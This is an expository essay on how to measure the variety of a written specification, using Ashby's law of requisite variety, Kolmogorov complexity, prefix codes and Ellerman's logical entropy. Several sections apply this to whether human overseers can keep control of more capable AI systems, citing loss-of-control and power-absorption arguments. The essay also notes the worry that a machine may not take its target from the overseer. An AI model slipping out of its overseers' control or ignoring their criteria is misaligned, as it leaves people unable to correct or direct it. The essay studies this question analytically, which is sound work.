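# How to Measure the Variety of a Specification: Its Length, the Distinctions It Draws, or the Work of Applying It

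## Ashby's variety and the question of how to count a specification

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping something steady despite disturbances. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Roughly, a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance that call for different responses. In one of Ashby's examples, a press photographer has twenty subjects, each of which needs its own exposure and focus. The camera needs at least twenty settings for all the negatives to come out equally dense and equally sharp.

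Ashby admitted that in cases like this the law is hardly worth stating. He thought it would become useful with very large systems, where intuition fails. Some writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to people who try to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. These writers worry that the overseers will run out of responses long before the machines stop producing new behaviour.

A natural reply is that an overseer doesn't have to match the system move for move, because it can state what counts as success in a sentence and then check for it. But a criterion only a few words long can still sort an enormous number of outcomes or be very hard to apply. Anyone who wants to compare the variety of an overseer with the variety of a machine therefore first has to decide whether to measure a written criterion by its length, the distinctions it draws, or the work of applying it.

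### Variety belongs to a set

Ashby defined variety as the number of distinguishable elements in a set. The series c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve entries but a variety of only three. He also used the word for the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits, so a pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. In Ashby's example, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but can't sex them, while his wife can sex them but knows nothing of breeds. He distinguishes 3 bits and she distinguishes 1, so together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes, or 4 bits.

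Variety depends on what the observer can distinguish. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 combinations. From far away, nobody can tell which arm is which, so "left arm up, right arm down" looks the same as the reverse, and the variety of the same semaphore drops to 36.

A less obvious consequence is that a single message has no variety of its own. Ashby makes the point with two soldiers, held prisoner by two different enemy countries, whose wives both receive the message "I am well". Country A lets its prisoner choose between "I am well", "I am slightly ill" and "I am seriously ill". Country B permits only "I am well", so there the words mean no more than that he is alive. The two women read the same three words and one of them learns a good deal more than the other. Country A's set of permitted messages has a variety of 1.58 bits and country B's has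 zero. (Ashby notes that silence is a possibility too. If silence counts as a message, the figures become 2 bits and 1 bit.)

Ashby calls it a constraint when the variety under one condition is smaller than the variety under another. British traffic lights have three lamps, which could show eight combinations if they switched independently. They show only four, so the constraint reduces the variety from 3 bits to 2. Constraints can be slight or severe, which Ashby illustrates with a squad of soldiers lining up in a single rank. An order that no man may stand next to someone with the same birthday rules out very few arrangements. An order that no man may stand to the left of a taller man rules out all but one arrangement, if no two men are the same height. A squad of ten has 3,628,800 possible arrangements, or about 21.8 bits of variety, and the second order removes all of it in one short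 sentence. Ashby doesn't dwell on how short that sentence is, but its length is the interesting part for the question of written criteria.

### The table game

Ashby derives his law from a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). Both can see a table. D moves first and picks a row. R sees which row D picked and then chooses a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if the letter is *a*. The first table they play on is this one:

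| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering D's 1 with β, 2 with α, and 3 with γ. R could also force *b* every time, or *c*, so R has complete control of the outcome.

Most tables are less kind. To get a general result Ashby sets one condition, which is that no outcome may appear twice in the same column. Under this condition R can't give the same answer to two different moves and get the same result. Now suppose that the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, and that R wants as few different outcomes as possible over all of D's moves. A given letter appears at most once in each column, so it appears at most *c* times in the whole table, so it can serve for at most *c* of D's moves. To cover all *r* rows R therefore needs at least *r*/*c* different letters. In logarithms this becomes

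V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's moves and V(O) that of the outcomes. This is the law of requisite variety. If V(D) is fixed, only a larger V(R) can lower the floor, or in Ashby's phrase, "only variety can destroy variety".

Ashby's worked case has nine rows and three columns, so the law sets a minimum of 9/3 = 3 different outcomes, or 3.17 − 1.58 = 1.58 in bits. R can't reach that minimum in Ashby's table. R can get the letter *k* in the first three rows, but the fourth row contains only *b*, and no letter in the fifth row appears in any other row. The best R can do is five different outcomes. The law rules out fewer than three outcomes but doesn't determine how close to three R can get.

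The formula can fail without the condition about repeats. Another of Ashby's tables has five rows and four columns, and the column γ reads *a, a, a, a, b*. R can answer D's first four moves with γ, without distinguishing among them, and has to switch to β only for the fifth. Two moves are therefore enough to hold the outcome at *a* against five disturbances. Someone who applied the formula here and forgot the condition would wrongly conclude that two moves must leave at least three different outcomes.

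Ashby corrects for this. If a letter can appear up to *k* times in a column, it can serve for up to *k* times as many rows, and the floor falls by log₂ *k*. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, write this correction as a constant K and attribute it to buffering, meaning whatever absorbs disturbances without any action by the regulator. (Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell.) They also warn that people often quote a stronger version, in which the controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances, and that this is not true in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poison in a fairly complicated environment, and copes with just two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements.

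Dewhurst (1991) is a harsher critic. He argued in *The Status of Requisite Variety* that the concept is a limited tautology, not a general law, and that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good options. Ashby would have agreed with about half of this. He wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment, because it is a statement about which arrangements are possible in a rectangular table, like the fact that four objects can form a square and three can't. A tautology can still be useful, but Dewhurst's complaint means that anyone who applies the law to a real regulator has to show separately that the situation resembles a table without repeats, since this doesn't follow from the inequality.

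### The argument that human overseers lack variety

The law can be applied to AI by treating the AI system's behaviour as D and the human overseers as R. The outcomes are what then happens to the things people care about. Suppose the system can bring about 2²⁰ situations (roughly a million), each of which needs its own correction, and the overseers can issue 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different corrections. If no correction gives the same result in two situations, at least 20 − 10 = 10 bits of variety get through, which means at least 1,024 different outcomes where the overseers wanted one. Choosing corrections more cleverly can't lower this bound, because it already assumes the best possible choice. If the system becomes more capable and the overseers stay as they are, the gap between its variety and theirs widens.

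Versions of this argument have been around for a few years. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) groups Ashby's law with other results about what a controller can know and do, including an information-theoretic limit on how far a controller can reduce disorder in a system it observes. Daniel Murfet's essay *The Queen's Dilemma* (2024) cites the law as suggesting "fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents inside companies, uses the law to argue that an audit carried out on one date has the wrong kind of variety to be the only check on a fleet of agents that choose their own paths.

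The most careful treatment is *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines being in control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. It makes requisite variety one of four conditions for control, along with being able to set and reset goals, having a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and keeping the goals of the parts in line with the goals of the whole. It also distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in practice. A heater that could warm a room in a blizzard, but has a setting that never lets it run at full power, has plenty of intrinsic variety but not enough effective variety. On the paper's reading, Ashby's law concerns effective variety. If anything, this makes the problem for overseers worse. A review board may have the formal power to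 take a hundred different actions, but if it meets once a month and nearly always approves, its effective variety is close to zero.

Other writers reach the same conclusion without relying on Ashby. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, drew attention to "Control Inversion", a paper by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre's summary, *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, compares humanity to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so that a year of its business passes in what feels like a week. Aguirre thinks that gaps in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control of a superintelligence impossible or meaningless, even if its aims were good. But he grants that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care, might in theory offer a way to keep control. Formally verifying a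 program means proving mathematically that it meets a written specification, so even on this pessimistic account a specification might help keep control where a human in the loop could not.

Ashby made the same kind of argument about politics. He reckoned that Hitler, whose control over Germany is commonly described as total, had exactly one man-power as a regulator. Ashby left it to the future to test this claim and said its chief virtue was that it was exact and uncompromising. The claim seems strange, since millions of people did what Hitler ordered. A dictator announces what he wants and relies on other people to respond to each event.

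### Saying what counts as success

That is more or less the reply to the argument about overseers, and Ashby provides the material for it a page after he discusses the dictator. He adds a controller, C, to the game, who chooses the target and whom R must obey. If R is a perfect regulator, C has complete control over the outcome, so when C says *b*, *b* appears, whatever D does. In the small table above, C has three targets, so each instruction carries 1.58 bits. If the table had a million rows and R could handle all of them, C would still be choosing between three targets.

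On this view, the overseer should stop trying to be R and be C instead. The law still holds, and something still has to match the disturbances one by one, but now the machine does it. *The CASE Framework* attributes much the same division of labour to people who run such systems. They hold that human review breaks down at the speed and scale of agents, so machines should absorb the variety while people set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. Chin and colleagues' definition of control also allows this arrangement, because it concerns whether people get what they want and doesn't require them to control the AI directly.

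The second part of the reply concerns the condition about repeats. The overseer rarely needs one exact outcome, and Ashby's regulator only has to keep the outcome inside an acceptable set, η, which for a living body might be a range of temperatures. In the nine-row table, no letter appears in every row, so a controller who insists on one particular letter can't always get it, but one who accepts any of *k*, *b*, *c*, *h* or *j* can always succeed with the same three moves. When all that matters is whether an outcome is acceptable, many different letters count as the same result, so the columns contain more repeats and the lower bound in Ashby's inequality drops.

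The reply is serious, and nothing in the law rules it out, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that the machine really does play R and takes its target from C. Whether it does is a large part of what worries people about AI. The second is that the overseer can produce the target. Ashby offers almost nothing here, because he assumes throughout the book that outside considerations have already fixed the goal, and he discusses only how a regulator might achieve it. His inequality has a term for the regulator's moves but none for the statement of their goal. The omission is harmless with three letters on a table, since C just names one. But when there are a very large number of possible outcomes and only some scattered subset is acceptable, C has to describe that subset.

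### A million strings and one short criterion

The *outcome space* is the set of results that might occur, and N is the number of them. A *specification*, or *criterion*, is a text that defines for a reader which of those outcomes are acceptable. The outcomes it accepts form the *acceptance set*, A, which is Ashby's η for the case where someone has had to write the boundary down. Chin and colleagues define a goal in almost the same way, as a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states. The *overseer* is the person or body that issues the criterion and answers for the result. A criterion is adequate if it accepts at least one outcome and accepts only good ones, and an overseer may issue one that is not adequate.

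Using a text to accept or reject outcomes requires an *interpreter*, which is whatever turns the text into a verdict on each outcome. The interpreter might be a machine, a library of formal definitions, a trained model or a person, and it need not be the overseer.

Suppose the outcomes are strings of twenty binary digits, so N is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and the variety of the outcome space is 20 bits. Let the criterion be "reads the same backwards". The string 11001010011001010011 passes. Changing any one digit makes it fail, because that digit no longer matches the one in the mirrored position. The first ten digits of a passing string can be anything, but the last ten must repeat them in reverse order. The acceptance set therefore has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members, about one string in a thousand. In Ashby's terms, the criterion is a constraint that reduces the variety from 20 bits to 10.

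Even here, which strings pass depends on the interpreter. Someone who read the strings as binary numbers and converted them to decimal would accept seventeen zeros followed by 111, because it becomes 7, which reads the same backwards even though the original string does not.

We can't say how much variety a criterion has until we say what we are counting. A criterion is a single message and, as Ashby's example of the prisoners' wives shows, a single message has variety only as a member of some set. We could count at least three things: the criterion's length, the distinctions it draws, or the work of applying it.

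One way to measure the variety of a specification is by the length of its text. "Reads the same backwards" takes 24 characters, including the spaces. This count fits Ashby's link between his law and communication, since he holds that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel. If an overseer is limited by how much they can write down and send, length looks like the natural measure. By this count, a low-variety overseer is one who can issue only short texts. This leaves open how much selection a short text can exert, which Ashby discussed under the heading of amplification.

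Another candidate is the number of distinctions the criterion draws. Ashby's variety was a count of the things someone can tell apart. Heylighen and Joslyn similarly say that a controller choosing between two alternatives must be able to represent at least two possibilities, and so one distinction. The count depends on what is being distinguished. The palindrome criterion seems to draw very few distinctions if we count its verdicts, which are only yes and no, but a lot if we count the strings it separates, since it distinguishes each of the 1,024 it accepts from each of the million or so it rejects.

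The remaining candidate is the work of applying the criterion correctly. Checking whether a string of twenty digits is a palindrome means comparing at most ten pairs. Not every short criterion is so easy to check, and the reply to the requisite-variety argument depends on somebody being able to check it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises this difficulty about human supervision of AI in general. A regulation can guarantee that a person is able to step in, but not that the person "can still tell whether intervention is warranted". An overseer in that position may have a clear statement of what counts as success and no way to find out whether a given outcome satisfies it.

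## The length of a specification

The description length of a specification, L, is the number of bits in its text, for a fixed interpreter. Computers often store text in ASCII at 8 bits per character, so L is 192 bits for the 24 characters of "Reads the same backwards". Teletype machines used 5 bits per character, enough for 26 letters and six other symbols. If one of the six is a space, L is 120 bits for the same text.

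The same criterion can have different lengths in different codes, so a length only means something once the code is settled. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) describes a code by its decoding function, a rule that takes a string of bits and returns whatever the string describes. Sender and receiver have to agree on this rule before they communicate. The interpreter of a specification plays the same role as the decoding function.

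L also depends on the wording. "A string is acceptable if and only if it reads the same backwards as it does forwards" picks out the same strings as the first version and takes 680 bits of ASCII. It would be odd to conclude that it has three and a half times the variety.

### The shortest program

One way to exclude padding is to measure the shortest text that would do the same job as the original. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at this idea in the 1960s, and it is now called Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts.

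A criterion is a function that takes an outcome and returns a verdict. Grünwald and Vitányi extend the definition to functions, so that a function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. For the palindrome criterion, this program is short and hardly grows as the strings get longer. A version that accepts only palindromes of exactly *n* digits has to include *n*, which takes roughly log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* + 1 bits in their standard code, or about 35 bits for strings of twenty million digits.

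Most criteria are not like this. Suppose someone decides the verdict on each of the 1,048,576 twenty-digit strings by tossing a coin. The resulting table of yeses and noes almost certainly has no description much shorter than the table itself. At most one such table in 1,024 has a program even ten bits shorter than the table.

Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. But no program can compute K for every string. If you have a working program of 500 bits, you know that K is at most 500, but there is no general method for confirming that nothing shorter would work. Functions are harder than strings, because before you accept a shorter program you need to know that it gives the same verdict on every input, and there may be infinitely many inputs. If there were only a million, you could check them all. So in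 practice people measure the text they have and treat its length as an upper limit on K.

### Why short texts are scarce

So far, length is only a measure of a text's size. It is related to choice because the number of short texts is limited.

Suppose an overseer sends criteria as strings of bits with no gaps between them. If 0, 00 and 000 are all valid texts, a receiver who gets 0000 can't tell whether it is 00 twice or 0 followed by 000. A *prefix code* avoids this with the rule that no text may be the beginning of another. For four criteria, the texts might be 0, 10, 110 and 111. A receiver who reads 0111100 from left to right can read it only as criteria 1, 4, 2 and 1.

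The price of this rule is a limit on how many texts can be short. If the lengths of the texts are *l*₁, *l*₂ and so on, a prefix code with those lengths exists if and only if

2^(−*l*₁) + 2^(−*l*₂) + … ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so the code is full, and nobody can add a fifth criterion without lengthening the text of one of the others.

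*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves the inequality by matching each text to a piece of the line from 0 to 1. If you write each point on the line as a binary fraction, the fractions that start with 0 fill the lower half, those that start with 10 fill the next quarter, and those that start with 110 and 111 fill an eighth each. In general, a text of *l* bits takes up a piece of length 2^(−*l*). The pieces can't overlap, because no text is the beginning of another, so together they can't be longer than the line. Conversely, if a list of lengths satisfies the inequality, you can cut pieces of the right sizes from the left end of the line, longest piece first, and read off the texts.

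So a text of L bits uses up a share 2^(−L) of the line, which is also the probability that L tosses of a fair coin, written down as 0s and 1s, will produce that text. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured the information in a message of probability *p* as log₂(1/*p*). If *p* is 2^(−L), the information is L bits, which equals the length of the text.

But *p* here must be the probability that the overseer issues that criterion, which need not equal 2^(−L). Grünwald and Vitányi call the link between lengths and probabilities "nothing more than a formal correspondence". The table compares the same four texts for three overseers who issue them with different probabilities. The last column is the *entropy*, the average information per message.

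| How often the overseer issues criteria 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Average length in bits | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 25% each | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 97% | 2.97 | 0.24 |

The code fits the first overseer perfectly and is a little wasteful for the second. The third nearly always sends 111, which is three bits long but gives the receiver about 0.04 bits of information because it is so predictable.

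The average length is at least the entropy in every row, and Shannon proved that it must be. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) derives this limit from Gibbs' inequality, according to which a code built for the wrong probabilities is longer on average than one built for the right ones. A code can come close to the limit using the method in *Information vs Dimension* (2024), which gives each message a length of log₂(1/*p*), rounded up to a whole number. The shares then add up to at most 1, the sum of the probabilities, so the Kraft inequality guarantees that the code exists, and rounding up adds less than one bit per message. The third overseer could do even better by giving the one-bit text to the usual criterion and longer texts to the other three, which would lower the average from 2.97 bits to 1.05.

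### The penny stamp

Length and variety can differ by far more than this. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby asks how much design goes into producing a penny stamp, first if the stamp is treated as 15,000 half-tone dots, each with one of ten possible intensities, and then if it is treated as the final form that Her Majesty selects from three submitted designs. He then asks the reader to explain why the two answers differ.

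If a stamp is specified as 15,000 dots, each with ten possible values, each dot has a variety of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the whole stamp has about 49,829 bits. If the same stamp is specified as a choice among three designs, it has a variety of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The first figure is more than thirty thousand times the second.

The two calculations give different results because the first covers all 10^15,000 patterns that the dots could form, and the second covers only three. Other people had already reduced the patterns to those three before the Queen chose. Their reduction accounts for about 49,827 bits of selection, and her choice added the last 1.58. Ashby's rule is that when selection happens in stages, the total can't exceed the sum of the separate selections. In his example, a 2-bit selection followed by a 3-bit selection can't single out one card from a pack of 52, because that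 takes 5.7 bits, and the missing 0.7 has to come from somewhere. By the same rule, if the Queen contributed only 1.58 bits to the selection of the stamp, someone or something else contributed the rest.

Ashby suggests imagining that the designer has to do all the work by telephone. The Queen can say "the second one" if the printer already has the three designs, but somebody has to read out 15,000 intensities if the printer has only a blank sheet.

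Neither answer is the Kolmogorov complexity of the stamp. A very short program could produce a stamp whose dots all had the same intensity, but the first calculation would still give 49,829 bits because it depends only on the number of dots and possible intensities.

### How much design is in one machine?

Just before he sets the exercise, Ashby extends the point he made with the prisoners' wives to machines. He warns that his method cannot answer the question "how much design is there in this machine" if we leave out what the machine might have been, because "the measure exists only over the set of possibilities". The measure applies to the communication between designer and machine. He makes the same point about the genes that determine a heart's form. An earthworm's genes lead to an earthworm's heart and a frog's genes to a frog's heart, and the claim that genes determine the heart is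 shorthand for this match between a set of gene patterns and a set of hearts.

Another of Ashby's exercises concerns a pamphlet, which is closer to a written specification. The pamphlet takes ten minutes to read aloud at 120 words a minute, and if English has a variety of, say, 10 bits per word, that makes 12,000 bits. Ashby then asks what set this figure refers to. His answer, at the back of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, is the set of all possible English pamphlets that take ten minutes to read. Anyone who treats the length of a specification as its variety similarly assumes that the overseer could have issued any text of that length.

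Kolmogorov was unhappy with measures that depend on a set. He granted that they suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he didn't see how to apply them to the information in a novel. He presented his own definition's reference to individual objects as an advantage. In a way he answered the question that Ashby set aside, because, given a reference computer, it takes a definite number of bits to specify one particular machine or one particular stamp.

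I don't think there is a real conflict here, because the two men were measuring different things.

The argument about overseers relies on Ashby's variety, which is the number of alternatives available to choose from, rather than on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest description of an object. This is because Ashby's law of requisite variety limits a regulator by the number of different moves it could have made.

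### One text and the overseer's menu

Applying Ashby's way of counting to an overseer gives the *choice bits*, C, the base-2 logarithm of the number of different criteria the overseer could have issued. Unlike L, which is a property of one text, C is a property of the whole set of possible criteria, so it stays the same whichever one the overseer picks.

C can be tiny even when the text is long. Suppose a committee must adopt one of two safety standards drafted by outside experts, each 300 pages long with 3,000 characters per page. Whichever standard it adopts, L is 7.2 million bits in ASCII and C is 1 bit. Compression would shorten the text considerably, but not to anywhere near 1 bit. If the experts submit only one standard and the committee must adopt it, C is zero. C was also zero for the prisoner in country B, whose only possible message, "I am well", takes 72 bits in ASCII.

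Grünwald and Vitányi note that a source with only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complex the messages are. Ashby gives a biological example, in which an animal's courtship signal carries 1 bit because the only messages are "courting" and "not-courting". He says the complexities of the molecule and the ritual are irrelevant. He also counts the same selection of 1.58 bits for someone who buys one of three radios, an engineer who settles on one of three circuits, and an owner who turns a switch to one of three positions, no matter how much wiring is inside.

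The two measures agree when the overseer can use every text of a given length and no two texts express the same criterion. In the example of the twenty-digit strings, the interpreter could read each twenty-digit text as an order to accept only that string. The overseer would then have 1,048,576 texts, each expressing a different criterion, so L and C would both be 20 bits. If the interpreter ignored the last digit, every two texts that differ only in that digit would express the same criterion. There would then be 524,288 criteria, so C would drop to 19 bits while L stayed at 20.

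### The case for using length anyway

Even so, there is a decent case for using length to measure an overseer's variety.

Length puts a ceiling on C. If an overseer uses a prefix code and can't send more than L bits, each text takes up at least 2^(−L) of the line, so there is room for at most 2^L texts, and C can't exceed L. For example, an overseer who can never send more than 100 bits has at most 100 choice bits, whichever prefix code they use. The ceiling depends on the longest text the overseer could have sent, not on the length of the one they did send. With the four-criterion code above, an overseer who sends 0 uses one bit but still has a C of 2 bits. Similarly, an overseer who could have written any of a million rules may choose a very short one.

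Length is also much easier to measure than C. Anyone with the document and an agreed code can count the bits. To work out C, you have to know what else the overseer could have issued, and usually nobody has written that down. Even the meaning of "could" may be unclear. A committee might have the legal power to draft any standard it likes but have only ever adopted what its staff proposed, so people could disagree about whether its C is enormous or close to zero.

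Using length also has a mathematical justification, at least on average. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that if a computable rule gives the probability of each message, the average Kolmogorov complexity of the messages is at least the entropy, and at most the entropy plus the complexity of the rule and a constant. So when the rule is simple, the average length of the shortest descriptions is about equal to the average information the messages carry.

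The committee with two standards is consistent with this theorem. Its entropy is at most 1 bit and its messages are very long, but the rule "adopt one of these two standards" is also very long, because stating it in full requires including both standards. Almost all of the gap between L and C is the length of this menu, which the committee didn't write. So a long specification is little evidence of how much its overseer chose until we know who drafted the options.

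## The distinctions a specification draws among outcomes

Another way to compare specifications is by how they sort outcomes, regardless of their wording. Grouping outcomes that get the same verdict produces a *partition* of the outcome space, a division into non-overlapping groups called *cells*. The palindrome criterion makes two cells, one of 1,024 strings that pass and one of 1,047,552 that fail.

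A *distinction* is a pair of outcomes in different cells. Any palindrome forms a distinction with any non-palindrome, but two non-palindromes never do, even if they share almost no digits. The philosopher David Ellerman builds a theory of information on such pairs in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and Its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021).

### Three ways to count

Suppose a partition has *m* cells, which hold shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of the outcomes. The simplest measure is the logarithm of the number of cells,

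log₂ *m*

This is Ashby's variety, applied to the set of possible verdicts. Every yes/no criterion that accepts some outcomes and rejects others gets 1 bit.

The Shannon entropy also takes account of the sizes of the cells:

H = *p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + *p*₂ log₂(1/*p*₂) + …

This is the average information per message again, except that the messages are now verdicts on outcomes picked at random.

Ellerman's own measure, *logical entropy*, is the share of ordered pairs of outcomes that are distinctions. There are N² ordered pairs, if we count (a, b) and (b, a) separately and include each outcome paired with itself. A cell with a share *p* of the outcomes contains (*p*N)² pairs that the partition doesn't distinguish. Subtracting these from the total and dividing by N² gives

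h = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

So the logical entropy h is the probability that two outcomes drawn independently at random get different verdicts. *Information as Distinctions* (Ellerman, 2013) shows that *m* cells give the highest entropy when they are equal in size, with a Shannon entropy of log₂ *m* and a logical entropy of 1 − 1/*m*.

The formula predates Ellerman's work, and he doesn't claim to have invented it. Corrado Gini published it in 1912 as an index of diversity, and Alan Turing used the sum of squares in his wartime code-breaking. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, said that any statistician who wanted a measure of homogeneity "would have taken about two seconds to suggest" that sum.

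### Why Ellerman counts pairs

Ellerman adds a reason to treat the distinction as the basic unit of information. The argument starts from an analogy by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who thought that information should be to partitions what probability is to subsets. When all outcomes are equally likely, the probability of a subset is the number of its elements divided by N. To complete the analogy, we need to know what to count in a partition.

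*The Way from Rota to Quantum Mechanics* (Ellerman, 2025) argues that distinctions are to partitions what elements are to subsets. One subset lies inside another exactly when all its elements belong to the other. One partition can be made by splitting the cells of another exactly when it keeps all the other's distinctions. Combining two subsets gives a subset with the elements of both, and applying two partitions at once gives a partition with the distinctions of both. Rota had tried to use Shannon entropy as the size of a partition, but Ellerman thinks he should have counted distinctions directly.

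On this view Shannon entropy measures the same thing in a different way. Ellerman (2018), in *Counting Distinctions*, retells a story from Rota's lectures in which the Devil secretly picks one element of a set and must truthfully answer yes/no questions about it. With eight elements, three questions are enough if each one halves the remaining possibilities. The first question makes 32 distinctions (counted as ordered pairs), the second adds 16 and the third adds 8, for a total of 56, which is every pair except the eight elements paired with themselves. All of these distinctions are needed, because if the questions left two elements undistinguished and the Devil had picked one of them, you couldn't tell which. The Shannon entropy of 3 bits is the number of questions needed to make all the distinctions, and the logical entropy of 56/64, or 7/8, is the distinctions as a share of all ordered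 pairs.

The analogy doesn't show that logical entropy is the right measure for every purpose. *Coding-Logic Correspondence* (2025) notes that logical entropy usually doesn't set the limit in coding problems. Ellerman agrees that Shannon entropy is better suited to coding and communication. Shannon entropy is therefore the better choice if the concern is how many bits of verdict an overseer has to receive or pass on. Logical entropy is easier to interpret, since it is the chance that two random outcomes get different verdicts.

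### Demanding criteria draw few distinctions

The table shows the three measures for four yes/no criteria for twenty-digit strings. The last column gives log₂(N/|A|), which measures how far each criterion narrows the outcome space.

| A string passes if it… | Strings accepted | Log of cell count | Shannon entropy | Logical entropy | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| begins with a 1 | 524,288 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 bit |
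| reads the same backwards | 1,024 | 1 bit | 0.011 bits | 0.002 | 10 bits |
| is one particular string | 1 | 1 bit | 0.00002 bits | 0.000002 | 20 bits |
| is anything except that string | 1,048,575 | 1 bit | 0.00002 bits | 0.000002 | 0.000001 bits |

The criterion that accepts a single string is as strict as a criterion can be without rejecting everything. It narrows the space by 20 bits, but its entropies are close to zero.

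A yes/no criterion distinguishes each accepted outcome from each rejected one, so it draws 2|A|(N − |A|) distinctions, counted as ordered pairs. This number is largest when the criterion accepts exactly half the outcomes, which gives about 550 billion distinctions out of 1.1 trillion pairs. A criterion that accepts only one string draws just 2,097,150, because nearly all pairs consist of two of the 1,048,575 rejected strings, which it treats alike. Once a criterion rejects more than half the outcomes, making it stricter reduces the number of distinctions it draws.

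The 20 bits do appear in Shannon's formula. In *Counting Distinctions*, Ellerman writes the entropy of a partition as an average over its cells, where a cell with share *p* has value log₂(1/*p*). The accepted cell has a value of 20 bits, but the average weights it by its share, which is about one in a million. If you tested random strings, nearly all would be rejected, and you would learn almost nothing. An efficient code could record the verdicts on all 1,048,576 strings in about 21 bits, because it mostly has to record the position of the single accepted string.

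A machine used to satisfy the criterion won't produce strings at random. Ellerman's formulas also work when some outcomes are more likely than others, so we could use the machine's actual probabilities. If it produced the accepted string half the time, the Shannon entropy would be 1 bit and the logical entropy 0.5. If it always succeeded, both would be zero. But the criterion is the same in both cases, so these figures depend on how often the machine succeeds. Weighting all outcomes equally avoids this, but it describes a random process that nobody intends to run.

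The last two rows of the table show a more basic problem. "Is this one string" rejects all but one outcome, and "is anything except this string" rejects only one. Both divide the outcomes into the same two cells, with the labels swapped, so any measure that depends only on the partition must give them the same value. *The Logic of Partitions and Partition Logics* (2026) also turns each proposition about an outcome into a question with two cells, and a proposition and its denial give the same question. To know how much a criterion rules out, you also need to know which cell is the acceptance set. The distinctions a criterion draws and the amount it rules out are therefore separate quantities, though people might call a criterion "discriminating" for either.

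### Rare species and small cells

The three measures are in different units, so they are awkward to compare. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they measure the diversity of a population in which some species are rare, and they often use *Hill numbers*, which convert each measure into an effective number of equally common species. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) shows that the Hill number of order 0 is the number of species and the Hill number of order 1 is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which is 2^H when H is in bits. The Hill number of order 2 is one divided by the sum of squared shares, or 1/(1 − h).

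If we treat cells as species, the palindrome criterion has 2 cells by the first measure, 1.008 by the second and 1.002 by the third. The criterion that accepts one string has 2, 1.00001 and 1.000002 cells. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) explains that low orders emphasise rare species and high orders emphasise dominant ones. The count of cells gives a tiny acceptance set the same weight as the huge set of failures, whereas the two entropies give it almost no weight.

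*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) uses "variety" to mean only the number of types, and treats the balance between them as a separate component of diversity. Ashby uses the word the same way. Anyone putting a partition into Ashby's inequality should probably start with the number of cells, and use the entropies to describe how evenly the criterion divides the outcomes.

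### Scores, rankings and lists of requirements

Many specifications require more than a yes or no. Suppose the interpreter gives a string one point for each of its ten mirrored pairs of digits that match. The palindromes get 10, 10,240 strings get 9, and so on down to the 1,024 strings that get 0. The interpreter could also report exactly which pairs match. The table compares both reports with a plain pass or fail.

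| What the interpreter reports | Cells | Log of cell count | Shannon entropy | Logical entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit | 0.011 bits | 0.002 |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.46 bits | 2.71 bits | 0.824 |
| Which of the ten pairs match | 1,024 | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0.999 |

The interpreter can make the same ten comparisons each time, and only the report changes. If the overseer tells a machine to get the top result, the same 1,024 strings succeed in all three cases. The extra distinctions are all among strings that fail, so they don't make the overseer's demand any stricter. They could still be very useful to a machine that has to search for a palindrome, since it could fix one pair at a time and check that the score goes up.

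Something similar happens when a specification lists several requirements. Suppose a string must begin with a 1 and also read the same backwards. If the interpreter reports on each requirement separately, there are four cells, or 2 bits. The Shannon entropies of the two requirements add up to a combined 1.011 bits, because knowing the first digit tells you nothing about whether the string is a palindrome. The combined logical entropy is 0.501, slightly less than the sum of 0.502, because both requirements distinguish some of the same pairs. Ellerman proves that any two partitions have distinctions in common, unless one of them has only a single cell.

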